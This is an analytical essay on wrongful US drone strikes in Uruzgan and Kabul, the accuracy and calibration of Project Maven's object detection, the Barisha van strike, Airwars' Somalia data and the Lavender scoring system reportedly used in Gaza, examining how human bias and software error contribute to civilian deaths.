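Central Command first said the strike had eliminated an "imminent" threat from the Islamic State's Afghan branch. On 17 September it admitted that the strike had been a mistake (JURIST, *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors*, 2021). The defence secretary then asked the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, to investigate.

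Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his main finding, "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Said found that the people involved had "truly believed" they faced an imminent threat. He found no violation of the law of war and recommended no discipline. The Pentagon classified the full report, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which messages failed to get through.

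Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the video contained evidence of children at the site two minutes before launch. According to The Washington Times (2021), Said thought the analysts could easily have missed it. That is plausible, since people looking for a bomb may not notice a small figure in a courtyard, so failing to see children on the video was poor evidence that none were there.

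More details became public in January 2023, after The New York Times sued for military records. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes 66 partly redacted pages from a Central Command investigation. According to Truthout's account of these pages, analysts reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours that it had killed at least three children. Yet hours after the strike, officials were still saying publicly that they had "no indications" of civilian casualties. Others in the military had the analysts' reports, but these officials may not have received them.

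### Why hours of watching did not help

Long surveillance should make mistakes less likely, because observers have more chances to discover that a belief is false. In Uruzgan, however, the Americans treated opposite observations as support for their belief that the passengers were fighters. They took a visible rifle as a sign of this, and when they saw no rifles, they assumed the passengers were hiding them. They interpreted driving towards Khod as an attack and driving away from it as a flanking movement.

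This is a mistake in logic as well as a bias. Suppose a crew is 80% sure that a truck carries fighters, and has an even chance of seeing a rifle if it keeps watching. If a rifle would raise its confidence to 90%, then seeing none must lower it to 70%, because the two possible results have to average out at the original 80%:

*0.8 = (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.7)*

If seeing a rifle makes the crew more confident that the passengers are fighters, seeing none should make it less confident, though only slightly if fighters usually hide their rifles. A crew that becomes more confident in both cases may not discover its mistake by watching longer.

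Another problem in Kabul was that the tip fitted a great many drivers, because the Corolla is one of the most common cars in Afghanistan. Suppose, for illustration, that the city had 5,000 white Corollas and one carried a bomb, and that the bomber's car was 100 times as likely as any other to stop at the suspected compound and, independently, five times as likely to be carrying containers. The chance that a Corolla doing both was the bomber's would still be only about 9%. If the compound had no connection to the Islamic State, the stop would not be evidence of anything, and the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

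After the airport bombing, a commander could hardly ignore a 9% chance of another. That was reason to keep watching the car, or to stop it if possible, but it was far below the "reasonable certainty" that US forces require for positive identification. Watching Ahmadi run errands for more hours would not have raised the probability much, because aid workers and bombers both drive around, visit buildings and load things into cars. To tell them apart, the strike cell needed a different kind of information, such as who owned the compound or where Ahmadi worked.

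Missing information of that kind was less of a problem in Uruzgan, where people in Florida and Kandahar had noticed that the vehicles were leaving. The prevailing belief influenced the screeners too, and one of them found the prayer suspicious. But they did not have to decide whether to fire, and they checked the vehicles' route on a digital map. They told the Predator crew about their doubts, but the crew disagreed and didn't pass them on. Headquarters later reached a similar conclusion but did not tell the captain. As a result, the captain, who had the authority to order the strike, had less contrary evidence than several people without that authority.

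In Said's public account of the Kabul strike, the clearest contrary evidence was on the video, but nobody in the strike cell noticed it in time. Better communication could have prevented the Uruzgan strike, but it could not have conveyed the evidence that the Kabul strike cell had missed.

### Pattern of life and the "military-aged male"

A pattern of life is a picture of someone's routine that analysts build from prolonged surveillance and use to infer the person's role or intentions. It can be useful if the analysts know what is normal for that person or place. For instance, they might notice that a shopkeeper who always closes at six has begun receiving deliveries at midnight.

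The Americans had no such baseline for the travellers in Uruzgan, whom they had never seen before that morning. Benton nevertheless told McHale several times that the vehicles showed a suspicious "pattern of life". In Kabul, the strike cell had followed Ahmadi for a single working day, about eight hours. In neither case had the observers seen much of a routine. They compared what they saw with their idea of how insurgents behave, without knowing how often other Afghans did the same things.

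Critics argue that this shifts the burden of proof onto the people under surveillance. Gregory asks what the passengers could have done to look like civilians, when they already were civilians and did not know anyone was judging them. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind such strikes "often razor thin". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued that Said's own account raised questions about the whole drone programme's methods.

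The term "military-aged male" has a similar effect. It describes only sex and apparent age, and most of the men it covers in any Afghan district are farmers, shopkeepers or students. But in Uruzgan, the captain based his positive identification partly on the passengers' "demographics". McHale wrote that the term implied all adult men were combatants, and recommended banning it. An intelligence source quoted by Holder said the military counted such men as enemies killed in action unless evidence proved otherwise.

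The Americans had grounds for suspicion, and the criticism goes too far if it implies otherwise. The Taliban were discussing an attack near Khod, and the troops later found explosives, 1,000 machine-gun rounds and 100 sacks of a fertiliser used in bombs. A group of men travelling at night was worth investigating, mainly because nobody knew who they were. But the Americans gradually came to treat this lack of knowledge as evidence against the men.

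### The military's defence

Said defended the strike cell mainly by pointing to how little time it had. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes him as saying, "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks," whereas the strike cell had hours. An anonymous official quoted by The Post Millennial said the forces involved thought they had to hit the car before it got closer to the airport. Three days after the bombing, a decision not to fire could also have led to many deaths.

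This explains much of the pressure in Kabul, but lack of time was only part of the problem. The screener in Uruzgan needed a few minutes and a map to see that the vehicles were not flanking anyone. Uruzgan also makes it hard to accept Said's description of the Kabul strike as "very unique" and his warning against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes. In both cases, US forces attached a general warning to particular vehicles, misread everyday behaviour and failed to recognise children.

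Officers also defend drones by arguing that a crew able to watch for hours can wait until it is sure. "We own time," the commander of one Predator wing said in 2009. Even the Uruzgan strike offers some support for this, because the gunship crew hesitated to fire without a better look. When a crew sees a child and holds its fire, the system has worked as intended, and the case will rarely lead to a public inquiry.

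The mistaken strikes in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021 cannot show how often surveillance fails. Without records of the attacks that crews called off, people outside the military also cannot check how many wrongful strikes surveillance has prevented. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* suggests that the known errors were not isolated. Central Command told the newspaper that mistakes happen "even with the best technology in the world" and that it tries to learn from them.

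### The remedies

After Uruzgan, McChrystal approved more realistic training, standard terminology and a mobile team to retrain command posts. He also asked the Air Force for guidance on using drones. In 2012, an Army handbook warned that words such as "flanking" could lead to unfounded assumptions about hostile intent. It would be safer for a crew to report that three vehicles are 12 kilometres away and heading west, because a captain can check that on a map.

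McChrystal agreed with McHale's recommendation about the term "military-aged male", but an investigation from The Nation, republished by Type Investigations (2013), found that the mindset behind the term still pervaded the chain of command. In 2021, Said recommended that the military do more to prevent confirmation bias.

One way to do so is to appoint a "red team" to argue against the identification. For Ahmadi's car, it might have asked how many white Corollas were in Kabul, who really used the compound and what else the containers could hold. Such a team probably needs to be able to speak directly to whoever can order the strike, since in Uruzgan the screeners and Cowan raised much the same objections, but these did not reach the captain. It also needs the power to delay an attack while somebody answers its questions, or a commander in a hurry can overrule it.

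Because Said's full report is classified, it is difficult to judge how far the military carried out his recommendations. The Pentagon's later cuts to civilian-protection staff have probably left fewer people to raise such objections.

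## Project Maven and the recognition of objects in drone video

In Uruzgan in 2010, analysts in Florida watched video from one drone. By 2017, US drones were recording far more video than such teams could watch. The Pentagon started Project Maven that year to have software pick out people, vehicles and buildings in the footage. Maven is a decision-support system, so a person still has to authorise any attack.

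### From a white dot to a map of targets

Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven in April 2017, and a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, ran it until late 2021. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, describes a demonstration that impressed Work, in which a start-up's program put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The start-up had trained the program on unclassified drone video for $120,000. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about the book, Manson says the Pentagon's larger aim was to make its decisions faster in preparation for a possible war with China.

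US special forces in Somalia received the software in December 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that early versions labelled clouds as flying school buses, and that in Afghanistan the next year the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The software improved, and during one raid it found someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

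Google supplied some of the early algorithms. After its employees protested in 2018, it decided not to renew its contract, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the most important contractor. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines detections from drone video with many other sources of data. Cukor wanted users to be able to click on a dot and get the coordinates for an attack.

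The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. In the first exercise, an algorithm and commercial satellite images helped the troops find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, 267 of them on the busiest day. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract then extended the system to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands. US forces have since used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

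The military has rarely said which strikes Maven contributed to. But in February 2024, after the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, US Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped to identify targets. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military later thought it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died. The deaths could have resulted from the software choosing the wrong place, or from a correct identification and a bad estimate of who was nearby.

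### How a detector works

To build an image detector, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of pictures and label each box, for example as "truck". A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, then predicts the boxes and labels for those pictures. After each prediction, the training software changes the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Eventually the network can find similar objects in pictures that nobody has labelled.

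Testers check the trained network on labelled pictures kept out of training. They usually count a detection as correct if the label is right and the network's box sufficiently overlaps the one a person drew. A common rule divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least 0.5.

The network also gives each detection a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the screen shows only detections that score above it. Suppose a long video contains 100 trucks, along with sheds, rocks and carts that look a little like trucks. A detector might perform like this:

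| Threshold | Trucks found | Trucks missed | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 285 | 25% |

These figures are invented, but every detector that makes mistakes has a similar trade-off. The best threshold depends on what the detections are for. An analyst looking for things to attack should worry most about false positives, while one checking that nobody is near a target should accept many of them, because missing a person is then the more dangerous mistake.

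### What the published accuracy figures mean

Reports of Maven's early accuracy differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a figure of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings, a week after combat trials began. Kraus writes that the early detections were wrong more than half the time. Manson's book says the first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%.

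Some of the disagreement may come from the word "accuracy", which can mean the share of real objects that the software finds or the share of its labels that are right. With the threshold at 0.3, the detector in the table finds 95% of the trucks, but three quarters of the boxes on the screen are wrong. An official who called it 95% accurate and an operator who called it 25% accurate would both be right.

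Maven's accuracy depends heavily on conditions such as snow. In February 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures leave out false positives, and a program could find every tank by labelling every large vehicle a tank. The drop in snow is still informative, because a detector learns whatever distinguished tanks in its training pictures, which may include the colour of the ground or the shape of a shadow.

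The same problem appeared at the start of the war in Ukraine, when the software had not been adapted to snow or tanks. The Americans collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and the results improved. A poor score can therefore go out of date within days, and so can a good one if the weather changes or the enemy hides its vehicles differently.

A detector that becomes less accurate in new conditions would be easier to manage if its confidence fell too. In a well-calibrated detector, about 90% of the detections that score 0.9 are correct. Ordinary training does not guarantee good calibration, especially for pictures unlike those in the training set.

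In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental targeting program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well when a sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy dropped to about 25%, but its confidence was still about 90%. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said, a remark that Military Times repeated in 2026.

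If 100 detections had an average confidence of 90%, a user would expect about 10 mistakes, but at 25% accuracy there would be 75. Raising the threshold would not reliably help, because many of the wrong detections would also have high scores. According to Fudzilla, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, blamed training data that contains too many pictures from one viewpoint. Makers of driverless cars can film more streets, but a military may have plenty of overhead images and very few from other angles, and it can't easily get new views of an enemy's missiles.

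Computer vision has improved a great deal since these tests, so they are a poor guide to what the best software can do in 2026. Outsiders have little newer evidence, because the Pentagon has for years exempted Maven from freedom of information requests, and what they do have is anecdotal. In March 2026, Manson told Bateman that algorithms trained on images of Chinese warships could sometimes recognise a destroyer, and that putting target recognition on the drones themselves had not been successful.

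Newer models combine vision and language, so a user can ask about a picture in ordinary words, such as whether the men beside a truck are loading crates or mending a tyre. The answers could provide some of the context that a box and label leave out. But a good score on general image tests would not show how well such a model works on grainy infrared video of a place that was not in its training data. According to Manson, the language models that US forces used in Iran sped up the work around targeting but did not find the targets in imagery.

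### Why a truck is not yet a target

Even a perfect detector would have shown the Uruzgan crew only that there were three vehicles with people standing beside them. It might have spotted the children sooner, but it could not have established that the passengers were shopkeepers and students.

Object detection reaches only the first of Endsley's levels, perception. A truck carrying rockets may look like one carrying onions. A "person with a long object" may have a rifle, a shovel or a crutch, and civilians in many countries own rifles. If a fighter drops his weapon and raises his hands to surrender, the law protects him from then on, but a detector whose only label for him is "fighter" will still label him that way. Developers could add a label for raised hands, but it would miss fighters too wounded to raise them, whom the law also protects.

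More training pictures would not necessarily teach the software to tell fighters from civilians, because somebody has to label the pictures. A labeller can see whether a picture contains a truck, but the picture may not show whether the driver was a fighter or a civilian. If labellers guess from clothing, age and the time of day, the software will learn their guesses, including the assumption that a "military-aged male" is an enemy.

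The 18th Airborne Corps treated detection as one step among several. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes exercises in which soldiers found and located objects, filtered them "down to the lawful valid targets", set priorities and then assigned units to fire. The system also passes each request up the chain of command for approval.

It is harder to tell how much thought goes into the filtering. Kraus quotes an officer who recalled agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may only have been confirming that each object was what the label said, with the legal checks still to come. But those checks take time and need information from elsewhere, so they will come under pressure if the system produces confirmed objects faster than people can investigate them. General Chris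 Donahue, who commanded the corps when it was helping Ukraine, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer, was on his way home from an olive press in a van with two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. US helicopters attacked the van, killing the cousins. Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

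Maven's role in this became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that most US surveillance was focused on the compound, and that the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

The Pentagon says that all three men were enemy combatants. In NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), a Central Command spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, said that a helicopter had fired warning shots and the van had accelerated towards it. After the first attack, the men ran towards the compound without raising their hands. The troops took this as hostile intent, so the helicopter fired again. Urban acknowledged that the men had not opened fire and that the military had found no evidence that they had weapons.

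NPR then sued for the military's confidential report of June 2020 and analysed the redacted copy in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). According to the report, at 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just fought other people. It turned onto the road to the compound, where soldiers stood about 344 metres ahead of it, and drove another 165 metres while nobody tried to ward it off. At 11:27, an aircraft fired across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and the van was hit as it kept going. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on the unlit road.

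The report also mentions two earlier volleys near the village, which were supposed to keep civilians indoors. Barakat told NPR that he and his friends had seen no such warning. A pilot thought that secondary explosions showed there were weapons in the van, but investigators could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex on why the military considered the men combatants, if the intelligence supported it. Central Command later found no record that anyone had written one. The investigators apparently never contacted Barakat.

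NPR has much the better case about who the men were. The Pentagon's evidence is how they behaved over a minute or so, partly while under fire, and a frightened civilian might well have done the same. The military's defence of the troops is more persuasive. Dana Pittard, a retired major general, thought they were justified in protecting themselves from an unknown van at night, although he also found it natural for the driver to speed up. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, criticised the review for concentrating on whether the troops had acted reasonably and failing to assess properly whether they had killed civilians by mistake.

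In 2024, Central Command told NPR that it was close to finishing a second review to make a "final determination" of the men's status. Shabibi reports that the Pentagon never released the results.

If Manson's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha, and people decided that the van was hostile. The detection may still have contributed to the deaths, because people had to notice the van before they could attack it. However, the van was driving towards soldiers who would probably have seen it within a minute and might have fired at it from much closer. The detection gave people no information about the men inside, and no more than a few moments to get any.

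### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike can't show whether Maven made US attacks more or less dangerous to civilians. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, tried to examine a larger number in a study published in November 2026. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's account for Airwars (2026), the starting point is Manson's report that the software arrived at a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017. The study compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

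| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Strikes killed an average of 0.39 civilians each before December 2017 and 0.52 afterwards. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

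The evidence that strikes became deadlier is fairly weak. The proportions in the last row correspond to about 9 strikes before and at least 31 after, and with numbers this small, chance could easily produce the difference. The death counts also depend on which reports the researchers accept. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 244 to 407 alleged civilian deaths since 2007. Airwars considers 91 to 167 of these reasonably well supported or confirmed, while US forces have admitted five.

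Other changes could explain the rise in strikes. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Under Obama, US forces could generally attack suspected members of the armed group al-Shabab only if they threatened the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that the new directive allowed attacks on anyone the military judged to be a member. The administration also relaxed the requirement to be nearly certain that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

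These looser rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes some of their effect. The surge in strikes began before the software arrived, and Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes between Trump's declaration and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined.

The date Maven arrived does not show when anyone used it, because the special forces at first unplugged it. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it nearly impossible to establish the role of AI across enough cases. The study's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is sound, but researchers could hardly have detected a modest benefit in the same data. To measure the effect, they would need to compare strikes that used the software with similar ones that did not, under the same rules and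 in the same months, and only the Pentagon has the records for that.

### The case for the software

Maven's defenders argue that people are bad at watching video. *Point, click, destroy* describes a case in which US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the Maven team later ran the same footage through its software, the software found the shepherd in less than a second.

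One favourable example is weak evidence of how often the software would succeed, but it does show that a detector could help most in preventing strikes. The crew didn't need to know the shepherd's status or intentions to stop a strike, because an unexpected person near the target was reason enough to wait. Justifying a strike always requires more than detection.

One Maven team member claimed that the ten civilians killed in the 2021 Kabul strike would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Maven played no part in that strike. The video contained evidence of a child two minutes before launch, so a good detector might have alerted the strike cell in time. It would not have corrected the original mistake, because no label on a white Corolla could have shown that its driver worked for an aid organisation.

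Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot" and that the machine "can't be worse than a human". The Patriot that classified a British Tornado as a missile is a counterexample to the second claim, although its software followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from pictures.

The military also values speed. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an official account of Maven in the Army's V Corps, says that Maven lets analysts search thousands of hours of video for enemy vehicles and equipment. Ukraine's defence gives this argument some support, since faster detection helped the country hit the army invading it. Palantir goes further and calls the technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", a theme that TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) identifies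 as a new focus for the company.

A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained to Manson that people always say it will save lives, but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this complaint is overstated, because software can spot civilians whom people miss, but considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear. Faster targeting may also lead commanders to order more strikes. If software halved the share of strikes that killed civilians but allowed three times as many strikes, the number of strikes that killed civilians would rise by half.

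## Lavender and the scoring of people in Gaza

An object detector like Maven's can find a truck in a video, but people must still work out whether its driver is a fighter. Israeli intelligence officers say that in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, their army used software for that second task too. By their account, a program called Lavender rated Gaza's residents on how closely they resembled known militants, and officers checked the people it marked only very briefly before approving attacks on them. The Israeli military says Lavender is only a database and that military analysts verify every target.

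### What the officers described

The officers' account comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published that April. Six anonymous officers who had served in the war and worked with such software told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The program was meant to identify members of the military wings of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including the most junior.

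The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army let them adopt these names without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had selected each person. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

Lavender marked people, while a separate system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings and other structures as targets. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace-research institute, reports that Gospel produced up to 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year from human analysts. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people whom Lavender had marked and sent an alert when they entered their family homes. The army often bombed the house at night because officers found it easier to locate people at home than during military activity.

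### How a program scores likeness

The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe Lavender's method as "positive-unlabeled learning" in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their research on it. The army starts with a few people it has confirmed as militants, the "positives". Everyone else is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and undiscovered militants.

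The program combines records such as phone locations, messages, payments, video and family ties. It looks for patterns that distinguish known militants from other residents, then scores each resident from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble the militants. Someone sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had suggested features for such a program in a 2021 book, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Each feature is weak evidence alone, since a militant's cousin or plumber may be in the same group. Several together are stronger evidence, but only if they are reasonably independent. A family that flees its home may change address, phone and contacts in the same week, so one event can raise the score three times.

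The method also starts without any confirmed civilians, so if the program gives a high score to an unlabelled man, the data can't show whether it has found a hidden militant or made a mistake. To find out, somebody has to investigate him using information that didn't go into the score.

### What the military says, and what the evidence is

The Guardian published the officers' accounts alongside +972. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and that the database "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

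| Claim | Main evidence | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps a database on members of armed groups | Its own statement | Confirmed |
| It attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days | Its own announcement | Confirmed |
| Software scored residents as likely militants | Anonymous officers | Denies using AI for this |
| The software marked up to 37,000 people | Anonymous officers | Says the database is not a list of approved targets |
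| A check could last about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer | Says its rules require an independent examination |
| About 90% of the marks were right | Anonymous officers, describing an internal check | Gives no figure |

Calling Lavender a database does not settle whether it scored people, because a database can store scores. The denial about prediction is more specific and harder to reconcile with what Israeli officers said publicly before the war. In a February 2023 talk, Unit 8200's head of data science described using machine learning to find unknown militants from a list of known ones, though he stressed that people made the decisions. The unit's commander had argued in his book for a machine that would overcome the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Neither source shows how anyone used Lavender after October 2023.

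*Stop Saying "AI" (2026)* notes that public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

More witnesses have spoken since 2024. Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years for the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. This group is larger, but it is hardly an independent check on the 2024 report, because Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the same testimony.

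Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the witnesses saw only part of the targeting process and that other people made the decisions their estimates fed into. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* likewise reports that trained air force and legal staff take part. These objections are reasonable against the film's larger claim that Israel killed civilians as a matter of policy, but weaker against an officer's account of how long he personally spent on each name.

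### What "90% accuracy" could mean

According to Ynet, the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that the program was 90% accurate. If the sample was drawn from people the program had marked, this figure is its precision, the share of marked people who are militants. A list of 37,000 names would then contain about 33,300 militants and 3,700 people marked by mistake.

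But someone who hears "90% accurate" may think that the program catches 90% of militants and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. That would be far worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Gaza has 1.1 million adults and 30,000 of them are militants. The program would mark 27,000 militants, but also 10% of the other 1,070,000 adults, or 107,000 people. Its precision would be

*27,000 / (27,000 + 107,000) ≈ 20%*

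The reported list of 37,000 people rules this out, because such a program would have marked 134,000. If the program still marked 27,000 militants among the 37,000, its precision would be 73%.

| What the program does | Militants marked | Others marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten of the 37,000 marked people are militants | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| Catches 90% of militants and clears 90% of others (illustrative population) | 27,000 | 107,000 | 20% |
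| Catches 90% of militants and marks 37,000 people (same population) | 27,000 | 10,000 | 73% |

For the reported 90% of 37,000 names to be right, Gaza must have had at least 33,300 people who qualified as militants. If there were only 30,000, even a program that found every one of them would have been right about at most 81% of the 37,000 names. At 90% precision, Lavender would have wrongly marked only about one in 290 of the remaining adults, which is a demanding standard for a program that works from phone records and family ties.

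Chance in the sampling matters less than what the checkers counted as a militant and whether they used better evidence than the program had. If the unit had checked 300 names and confirmed 270, the true precision would probably lie between 86% and 93%.

### Who counted as a militant

Hamas governed Gaza, so many people worked for Hamas-run bodies without belonging to its military wing. Fortune (2024) reports that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. A program trained on such examples will pick out similar people, and a checker who uses the same loose definition of Hamas membership will confirm them as correct.

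If one in five of the 33,300 supposedly correct names belonged to a rescue worker, clerk or other civilian employee, precision would fall from 90% to 72%, and the list would contain more than 10,000 mistakes, with no change to the software. Former members and people who occasionally help a fighter raise similar problems, and lawyers disagree about some members who never fight.

Phones add another source of error because the program may correctly identify a militant's phone when someone else is using it. If a militant gives his old phone to his brother, the program may attribute the phone's past calls and locations to the brother. +972's sources said that Lavender also misidentified people who shared a militant's name or nickname. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel uses in Gaza and found that they rely on "faulty data and inexact approximations". It warned in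 particular that phone data does not accurately show where people are in Gaza.

Displacement also makes old patterns less useful. Moving often may have been unusual before the war, but bombing and evacuation orders forced most of Gaza's residents to do it. Maven had a similar problem with tanks in snow, but an analyst can see that mistake by looking at the picture.

The threshold was also a choice, because no score marks the point where a civilian becomes a militant. Officers who want more targets can lower the threshold. Noah Sylvia, writing for the Mediterranean research institute IEMed (2025), argues that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

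Precision measured at one score threshold does not apply to a lower one. If 90% of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were militants but only 60% of the next 17,000 were, the full list would be 76% right. An officer who remembered the earlier test would still think the list was 90% right.

### What a reviewer could learn in 20 seconds

The officers and the military agree that a person approved each strike, but they disagree about what that person knew. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, accepts that Lavender isn't one. It was a decision-support system with a human in the loop.

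An officer could check a target's sex in 20 seconds. Wolf (2025) explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the army reportedly knew of no female operatives, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The check would therefore catch every woman the program had wrongly marked, but it would miss wrongly marked men, such as a rescue worker or a militant's brother, however many times officers repeated it.

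To catch those mistakes, a reviewer would need to see what had raised the score, when somebody had last confirmed who was using the phone, and whether any evidence showed that the person had a military role. A reviewer who sees only the score has no evidence to check it against, and people already tend to accept a machine's output.

The military says that its analysts have such information. Michael Schmitt writes in Articles of War's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* that analysts can apparently open the raw intelligence behind Gospel's suggestions and consider other evidence. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar, writes in the journal *JUSTICE* that an authorised intelligence officer must approve every target an analyst identifies, and that other experts check the facts and the legality of an attack.

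According to Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, Mimran and a co-author, Gal Dahan, place the AI tools at a "very preliminary" stage of this process. If they are right, the 20-second check may have been only one of several. But the officer described it as the check made before authorising a bombing, and the others told Abraham that the army didn't require them to look at the intelligence.

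Both accounts could be partly true, because the military mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Records of how often reviewers rejected a name would help decide between them. If one in ten names was wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected roughly that share. A rejection rate near zero would suggest that they were approving the wrong names too.

The time available for each check depends on the pace of attacks and the number of reviewers. The army attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds in 35 days, or about 430 a day. Eighteen officers working eight-hour shifts could have spent 20 minutes on each target, and 107 could have spent two hours. Experienced analysts may have been scarce, and some names would have needed days of work, but the 20-second checks still seem to reflect a decision about speed more than a limit on the army's capacity.

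### The demand for targets

The officers described strong pressure to go faster. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," one said in Ynet's report. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts an Israeli newspaper's later report of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The army's chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said, and told him to bring down buildings.

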